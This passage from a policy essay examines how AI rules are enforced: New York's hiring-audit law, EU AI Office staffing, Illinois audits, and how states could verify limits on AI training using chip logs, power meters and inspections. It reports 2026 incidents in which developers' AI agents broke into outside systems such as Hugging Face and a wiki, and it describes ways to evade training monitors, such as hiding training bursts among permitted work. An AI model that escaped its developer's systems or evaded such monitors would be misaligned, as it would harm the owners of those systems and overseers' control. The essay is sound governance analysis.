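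A few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each site, as a determined applicant might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students and a follow-up survey found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

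These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because some may not have used such a tool, may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition, or may have sent notices by email. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, so the law changed at least one employer's behaviour. Most of the employers sampled hire Cornell graduates, and shops or warehouses may behave differently.

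A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had one. Nearly all of these companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software falls under the law. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central collection of reports and some employers or auditors replaced last year's report with the new one at the same web address.

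The audits that employers published look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.80. In a companion study, auditors said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several also said clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it.

An employer's lawyers might well advise it to hide a poor audit. The fine for a violation runs from $500 to $1,500 a day, so hiding one audit for a year would cost at most $547,500 if the city counted it as a single violation. The law doesn't specify whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job advertisement. Publishing a ratio of 0.60 could help rejected applicants win a much larger sum in court. The law therefore gives employers with the worst results the strongest reason to hide them, and the small risk of a fine does little to deter them.

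### What the city missed

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) is responsible for enforcing the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

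The clearest evidence came when the Comptroller's staff repeated DCWP's review of the published audits of 32 companies. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations. These involved audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. They remain potential violations because nobody has fully investigated them, and one company may account for several.

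The choice of companies makes the comparison worse for the city. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers known to have published an audit, and that all 32 companies came from those lists. The department was therefore checking employers that had made some effort to obey, and its review couldn't catch an employer that had published nothing.

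For everyone else, DCWP waited for complaints, and it received two in the whole period (Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026)), partly because of problems with the city's 311 telephone line. When the Comptroller's staff called 311 to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls were misdirected, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. But even if 311 had handled every call correctly, DCWP wouldn't have received many more complaints, because rejected applicants rarely know enough about the software to complain.

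The department also had a workbook for investigating these cases and access to the city's technology office for advice, but it used neither when it judged the 32 companies. It blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. That is a weak defence because an authority that waits for complaints about something applicants can't see will find little evidence either way.

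Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate without a complaint, which would be a better reason for its inaction. The Comptroller disagreed and concluded that the department may look for violations on its own initiative but rarely does. A clearer law would have stated whether the department needs a complaint to investigate.

DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, technical advice on bias audits and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a way to find violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the 17 violations the state had found.

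### New York's second attempt

The department has changed since then. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor has given the department more money and staff, and that it has a new research division for investigations that depend on data. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. Firms that defend companies have a commercial reason to stress such risks, but the department does have more staff and money.

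Levine's strategy for AI relies on enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, which covered an October city council hearing. The department will have to divide its attention between hiring tools and personalised prices, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. It had about 40 enforcement lawyers, 18 of whom protected workers under all the city's labour laws, according to the website Hearing Hearings' summary of an earlier hearing.

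The same department won $38.9 million from Starbucks because the company broke the city's rules on work schedules, so it can punish a large employer when it has the evidence. But job applicants are less likely to notice a violation of Local Law 144 than baristas are to notice a schedule change. To enforce Local Law 144 equally well, the department would have to look for employers that haven't published an audit and ask how they choose whom to interview.

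In May, council member Julie Won proposed an AI oversight office within the department. It would take complaints, warn the public and recommend action, but couldn't impose penalties itself. A complaints office would help applicants who already suspect that a tool was used. A public register would help more. Every large employer would have to state in it whether it uses a tool and why it thinks the law does or doesn't apply. Failing to do so would be a violation, and the city could see which employers hadn't reported.

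### How many people the authorities have

Europe's AI Office has much stronger legal powers than New York's department, but it also has few people to use them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its evaluation unit at 36 people just before the Office gained its powers in August. Three days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The two figures may include some of the same people.

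Even if all 38 were added to the 36, the total of 74 would be fewer than the hundreds of audit staff that Stein and colleagues think a jurisdiction the size of the EU may need. The first round of information requests alone went to about as many companies as the evaluation unit has members. According to estimates that Stein and colleagues collected, one thorough attempt to extract dangerous knowledge from a model could occupy the whole unit for a month.

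| Body | Resources | Can it compel access to a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 36 people in the evaluation unit in July 2026, with 38 joining the Office | Yes |
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff in early 2026 | No |
| CAISSI | A budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's | No |

The AI Office has the strongest powers but fewer evaluators than UK AISI, which has to ask for permission. The Office can hire outside experts, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also tests models. By 10 September, ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. But the Office still needs its own staff to direct outside experts and turn their results into a legal decision that will survive in court.

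Without enough staff, the Office has to take much of what companies tell it on trust. Several non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell made this complaint in an open letter to EU leaders in November. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, including those about how much computing a developer uses and how its models score in tests.

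National governments are further behind. Each member state was supposed to name a single contact point for market surveillance by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission they had one, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in Gao (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Without a working authority, an applicant who suspects the CV tool has nobody to complain to, and nobody can demand the software firm's records. The high-risk rules have been postponed to December 2027, which gives the other states time to catch up, but a state can name a contact point without having a team that can test software.

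The Commission has opened channels for complaints from the public, reports from companies that build on other developers' models, and confidential tips from people who work with AI providers. The tips are the most promising channel for overseeing frontier developers, because an engineer knows whether someone switched off a filter. The public complaint form may be less useful, since New York's experience suggests that people seldom complain about faults they can't observe.

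### Who will carry out the Illinois audits

Unlike the EU, Illinois leaves the work to private auditors, so the state needs fewer staff of its own, but somebody has to supply the auditors. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column in a trade publication for accountants, Bramwell (2026) says the law calls for a profession that does not exist.

That is true of the profession but perhaps too pessimistic about the audits. Suppose ten developers each need an audit team of six for four months a year. That is 240 person-months, or 20 people working full-time. Brundage and colleagues counted a few hundred people worldwide who evaluate the safety of frontier AI for a living, which would be enough for audits that mostly compare a developer's records with its promises.

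The White House Accord, the EU's Code of Practice and the AI Office all create demand for the same people, a year or more before the Illinois duty begins.

Accounting firms could supply much of the rest. An accountant can establish that a developer released a model before its safety tests finished, but the firm would have to hire a virologist to judge whether those tests would have caught a dangerous answer about viruses. The attorney general's office will need a similar expert, because a report of a "material deviation" from a safety framework is of little use to a lawyer who can't tell a serious lapse from a trivial one.

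The supply of auditors also depends on enforcement. Local Law 144 created a market for bias audits, but an employer that expects no penalty for skipping one has little reason to buy it. If Illinois accepts superficial reports from unqualified firms in the first year, developers will learn that a cheap audit is enough, and firms that train specialists will lose business to those that don't. The state would do more to develop the profession by rejecting a few early reports than by adding to the list of auditor qualifications in the law.

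### Who learned of the 2026 incidents, and when

An authority can order a remedy only after it learns of a failure. The table lists four incidents from summer 2026 in which developers' AI models got into or misused other people's systems. These were failures at the companies, not audits, but they show how quickly a finding reaches someone with the power to act.

| Incident | How the public learned of it | What EU officials are known to have done |
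|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face confirmed it in late July | Said OpenAI had told them first; later requested information |
| Anthropic's models at three other organisations | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Said Anthropic had told them first; later requested information |
| OpenAI's agents on DseWiki, a wiki in Graz, Austria | Outside researchers found it; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report |
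| OpenAI's agents at RubyGems, which distributes software for programmers, in May | Researchers published it on 11 September | No step specific to this case announced by 13 September |

Accounts differ on when the EU learned of the first incident, the Hugging Face break-in. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. But Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them privately before the incidents became public (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

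The officials are better placed to say what the Commission knew, though they also had a reason to look well informed two days before their new powers began. They didn't say how long before publication the companies had called. Benifei may still be right about Parliament, and his larger point holds on either account, because the Commission knew of the incidents through companies that chose whether to tell it, when, and what to say.

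The wiki case is more worrying because outside researchers found it before OpenAI or the AI Office did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about this one weeks before they confirmed it publicly. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, wouldn't say when the company's report had arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether it was on time. He warned that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company will take.

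Independent researchers did some of the detecting that the public might expect an authority to do. They had no right to inspect OpenAI, and nobody had asked them to investigate. In the RubyGems case, more than three months passed between the attack and publication.

### What the authorities did next

The Commission began by talking to companies. Its formal requests in August went mainly to those that weren't already talking to the AI Office, according to a report that Cornelißen cites. The Commission didn't say at first whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received any, but it confirmed in October that they had. By late November, according to a news report that Uuk cites, it had followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

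The Commission has the strongest powers over AI developers of any authority, yet almost four months after the disclosures it was still asking two of them how many incidents had happened. A careful regulator would ask this in writing even if it thought it knew the answer, because a false reply can bring a fine. But the Commission has not announced an evaluation, an order or a fine over any of the incidents.

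Four months isn't long for EU enforcement, and a rushed case could collapse in court. But a developer can release several AI models in that time, and any fault that let the first one escape may still be there in the next. While it investigated, the Commission could have sought binding interim commitments, such as a promise to test the most capable models only on networks that outsiders have inspected.

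Authorities elsewhere could do less. California had no right to a report on the Hugging Face break-in, Britain has no regulator for frontier models, and the US government's main response was the voluntary White House Accord. Outsiders learned many of the details from two OpenAI staff, who spent forty minutes reconstructing the incident at a security conference in Las Vegas on 5 August (Küsters, *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*).

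The lawyers' dispute over whether the AI Act covers escapes during testing matters most for the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it never released. Küsters notes that the duty to report serious incidents also depends on a model being on the market. If the courts agree, a developer would have to report an accident with the chatbot it sells but not with a stronger model it is still testing.

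Lawmakers could close that gap by requiring a report whenever a model, released or not, enters an outside system without permission. Illinois's 72-hour deadline would suit such a rule, provided the rule didn't also copy the state's condition that losing control of a model counts only when someone gets hurt.

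## Whether inspectors could verify claims across borders

A duty to report incidents works only if someone can detect unreported incidents. Within a country, the authorities can search an office or question staff under oath. An inspector in a rival state can do only what that state allows, and has to assume its officials might help the developer cheat. Treaty inspections would be worth little unless the inspectors could establish facts without trusting the host government.

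Governments have given up on rules because they couldn't agree on inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how, in early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over the number of on-site inspections each year under a complete ban on nuclear tests. Moscow offered three and Washington wanted seven. That August they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, and went on testing underground.

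### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries with civilian nuclear programmes don't divert nuclear material to bombs. Each country declares its material and the sites that hold it, and the agency keeps an account of the material at each site. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, inspectors should find 550 kg. They visit to weigh and sample the material, and between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

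These checks can show that a declaration is correct, meaning the listed material is where the country says it is, but not that the declaration is complete. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites while Iraq ran a secret bomb programme elsewhere. The IAEA later gained wider powers in countries that agreed to them, including short-notice visits to undeclared places and swabs that pick up tiny traces of enriched uranium. It also studies satellite images. The agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

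AI resembles nuclear power in some ways. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, just as the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Both technologies also need equipment that few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

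Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but AI has no equivalent material. A calculation leaves no residue to swab, so an inspector who arrives afterwards depends on records. If a spy copies a model's weights, the original is still there and nothing appears to be missing. The computing needed for a given AI ability also keeps falling, while the amount of uranium in a bomb stays roughly the same. Inspectors can weigh uranium without being able to take it away, but an inspector who can copy a model's weights has the whole product.

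### Shavit's plan for inspecting chips

Shavit's plan tries to create the missing records. It has four steps:

1. **Logging.** At random moments, built-in software pauses each chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer keeps the copy. The chip keeps a hash, a short code calculated from the copy that no other data should match.
2. **Transcripts.** The developer stores a training transcript for each model, which includes the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
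3. **Inspection.** Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the hashes and look for tampering. The developer has to produce a transcript that explains each hash, and the two sides rerun parts of the training to see whether it leads to those weights.
4. **Chip tracking.** Governments follow chips from the factory to their owners, so that nobody can keep a large number off the list.

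The logging has to happen at random because a developer that knew the time could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

Inspectors can examine a random sample of chips instead of every chip. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden training run. If each of the 1,000 holds a hash that reveals the run, inspecting 230 chips at random gives a 90% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>230</sup>) of finding at least one of them. If the run used only 100 chips, inspectors would need to examine about 2,300 for the same chance.

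Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could catch a training run of about 10<sup>25</sup> calculations anywhere in the world within a month, with 90% probability. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate assumes 10 million chips worldwide, but Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million, which would about double the work. Catching a run a tenth as large would require ten times as many inspectors.

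If the plan worked, inspectors could learn how much computation a training run used and which data and settings produced a model. They could check, for example, that a developer hadn't trained a model on forbidden virus research. They wouldn't learn what people did with the model afterwards, or whether someone had retrained a stolen copy on a few ordinary computers.

Shavit presented a design that still had unsolved problems. Many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold by 2023 lacked the necessary security features. Inspectors also had no dependable way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. A developer might also invent a plausible transcript of training it never did, and Baker and colleagues think inspectors would need further tests to catch that.

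### Methods that need less cooperation

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods for detecting forbidden training runs and data centres, sorted by what each requires from the country under suspicion.

| Methods | What they could reveal | How a state could evade them | How ready they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permission needed: satellites and heat sensors, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records, financial records | Large data centres and unusual purchases of chips | Bury the data centre or place it inside a power station; buy through shell companies | Governments already use most of them for other purposes; energy monitoring needs more research |
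| Permission needed: inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | Which chips a site holds, what a factory makes, whether developers follow agreed procedures | Hide hardware or code; falsify logs | The expertise exists, but inspectors need agreed standards |
| Special chips needed: location tracking and automatic reports of forbidden use | Where chips are and whether they break agreed limits | Alter the chip or fake its location | Engineers still have to develop the hardware |

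Inspections have the best precedent. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia to each carry out 18 inspections a year to count items such as warheads on missiles. But AI inspections could end as abruptly as the New START inspections, which stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

The closest precedent Wasil and colleagues give for automatic reporting is a set of Nvidia graphics cards that could detect when someone was using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia wanted to slow mining down, but by 2022 miners had found ways around the limit. A government trying to break such a restriction would have far more money and expertise than they did.

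None of the ten methods targets harmful use of a finished model. A developer that secretly used a dangerous model for its own research would go unnoticed unless it also broke a rule on training or data centres. Wasil and colleagues leave rules on use and on safety tests to future work.

### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues cover use as well as training. They adapted an IAEA framework and divided the problem into four checks:

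- The work a developer declared really happened as described.
- That work obeyed the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- No large data centres or groups of chips remain undeclared.

The first two checks test whether a declaration is correct and lawful, and the other two test whether it is complete. A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so good evidence on three is of little use if the fourth is easy to defeat.

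They then describe six largely independent ways, which they call layers, to make all four checks.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of the work they did | A state may hack the chips or distrust their maker | Some features exist, but attackers can probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Separate devices log samples of the data that chips exchange | Covering all the traffic would require redesigned equipment | Needs engineering |
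| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether chips did more work than declared | Small jobs disappear in the margin of error | Needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | A small, loyal team may keep quiet | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors compare what staff tell them | Staff may lie well | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | Other countries can't check secret evidence | In use for other treaties |

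The layers that depend on people are the most practical today because a large project is hard to keep secret. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. But AI may shrink those teams by automating their work, and an engineer who reports an authoritarian government risks worse than losing a job.

Chips with built-in security would give inspectors the clearest view, but they are far from trustworthy. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in security features of its own and AMD's chips. Replacing 4 million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore see more promise in separate devices, which both countries could examine and add to existing chips.

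Even all six layers together would cover only work that uses thousands of chips for months, so they would not cover a stolen or unregistered model, which someone could run on far fewer chips.

### Experiments with power meters

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Kimpson tested some of these ideas by clamping a sensor around the cable that supplies power to one Nvidia H200 chip. The sensor recorded how much current the chip drew while idle and while running a small language model. Kimpson trained a program on these recordings to recognize permitted work, then hid short bursts of training among ordinary requests to the model. The program detected all 188 bursts it was scored on, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

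An operator could defeat the program by training a model while inspectors were recording the permitted work. Mixing a minute and a half of training into about 28 minutes of recordings was enough to make the program miss one kind of hidden training. It still recognised ordinary training, so inspectors who tested it on ordinary training would have thought it was working.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) applies a similar idea to long training runs, which create a regular rhythm in the power supply. Its method catches most disguised runs within a day. About one in seven runs using the best disguise still escaped detection after a day, but that disguise required 93% more computing to get the same result. A state might accept the extra computing for a model it badly wanted, though a larger operation would also be harder to hide.

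A power meter can't show what a chip was used for, because helping someone design a vaccine would produce much the same reading as helping someone design a weapon. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) adds that inspectors can't tell from a power meter alone whether the declared work took place. An operator could declare a large job, do only part of it and use the remaining electricity for something else.

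Inspectors could compare the meter's readings with a log of the data entering and leaving the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record this traffic in a way both countries could trust. The gateway is only a schematic design so far, and like the meters, it would not reveal chips in a building that inspectors don't know about.

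### Chips that nobody declared

As the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls, Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden chips to be the first problem that inspectors can't solve. They reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals focused more on monitoring declared chips than on finding hidden ones.

The research group Epoch AI located the data centres that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence services could probably find more.

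Satellites reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At Shavit's figure of 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second for each chip, 10,000 chips would take 116 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, the size of training run at which the Illinois law starts to apply. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, they would take about nine and a half months. A state could therefore train a model of that size in a building that satellites might overlook.

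A state could also hide a larger site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or cameras could be used to detect one on the seabed. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies know how to build an underwater site, so their staff might reveal its existence.

Smuggling shows that chips are hard to track even when a government is trying. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang had never acknowledged before that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China.

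Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with US export controls. In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said the company had developed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that "no company alone" could stop it. Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Huang said he hadn't believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that Nvidia was still investigating.

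Jensen Huang's testimony left open how smuggled chips reached China and how many there were (McGuire, 2026, *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). An inspector who started from Nvidia's sales records would therefore have an incomplete list of the chips in China. A treaty could do better than export controls if the United States and China both registered their chips and let inspectors count them, though a government that wanted a secret reserve could help the smugglers.

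New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and stop production at any factory that refused. Governments would still have to find the chips already in circulation or wait for them to become obsolete.

### State secrets

Governments also have reasons besides cheating to refuse inspections. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the announcement. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, and they say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. US officials briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery is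 new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

The secrecy is sensible, but a treaty that gave Chinese inspectors white-box access to the models would let them ask a model to repeat the discovery. China would then have a way to attack systems that still use the old cryptography. The United States would almost certainly refuse such access, and China would do the same if one of its own models made such a discovery, so the most capable models would be the hardest to inspect.

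Britain's confirmation is better evidence than the companies' word alone, but it was possible only because the United States chose to brief an ally. A government that wasn't briefed can't check whether the weaknesses are as limited as the companies say.

The discovery could also affect the inspections. In several proposals, chips use cryptography to sign their records so that nobody can forge them. If one country secretly knew how to break the signatures, it could give the other country's inspectors false records that looked genuine. Outsiders can't tell whether the new weaknesses make this possible. The companies say the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Designers could use those, but China would have to trust them. Alternatively, the two countries could agree on shared standards.

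To protect secrets during a test, Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting country supply and guard a set of computers, while the inspected country controls what information can leave them. The developer would load its model, the inspectors would run an agreed test, and only a result such as "pass" or "fail" would come out. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a related method with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using security features in chips to run confidential tests. That was a pilot with a willing company, whereas a rival government might object even to releasing the result, because a "fail" on a hacking test would reveal that the model is good at hacking.

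### What an inspector could check

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how the United States and China might verify each other's promises. It concludes that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. The table applies the evidence to an inspector from a rival state.

| Claim | Could an inspector check it? | What it would take |
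|---|---|---|
| A declared data centre holds the chips on its list | Now | Permission to enter and count serial numbers |
| A declared data centre is switched off | Now | Inspectors on site who check that it stays off |
| A country has no undeclared data centre above 10 megawatts | Partly, now | Satellites and intelligence; a state could still disguise or bury one |
| A declared data centre is not secretly training a model | With further work | Sensors that work across thousands of chips, and recordings the operator can't corrupt |
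| A training run stayed within an agreed amount of computing | With further work | Secure logs and a reliable list of chips |
| A particular set of data produced a particular model | With further work | Transcripts that a developer can't fake |
| A model passed an agreed safety test before release | With further work | Computers that both countries trust, and proof that the released model is the same one |
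| Nobody is using a model for harm on a small number of chips | No | No known method without searching private computers |
| No secret copy of a model's weights exists | No | No known method |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as possible with today's technology but hard to carry out on a large scale. If governments signed a treaty this month, inspectors could confirm that chips were idle much more easily than they could tell what working chips were doing. The first agreement that countries could reliably verify might therefore be costly, because they would have to switch off many of their chips. Better sensors and logs would let them turn more back on.

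Germany and New York do not need any of this technology for the CV-screening tool, because neither government has much reason to suspect the other of faking applicant records.

To check the claim about biological weapons, an inspector might one day confirm that a particular model refused every dangerous question in a sealed test, but couldn't rule out that a copy without safeguards was running on a few hundred hidden chips. Baker and colleagues accept that such violations will get easier as chips and methods improve, and that verification can't prevent them forever. They see verification as a way to gain time, so that governments can learn what the newest models can do and prepare defences before many others can build such models.
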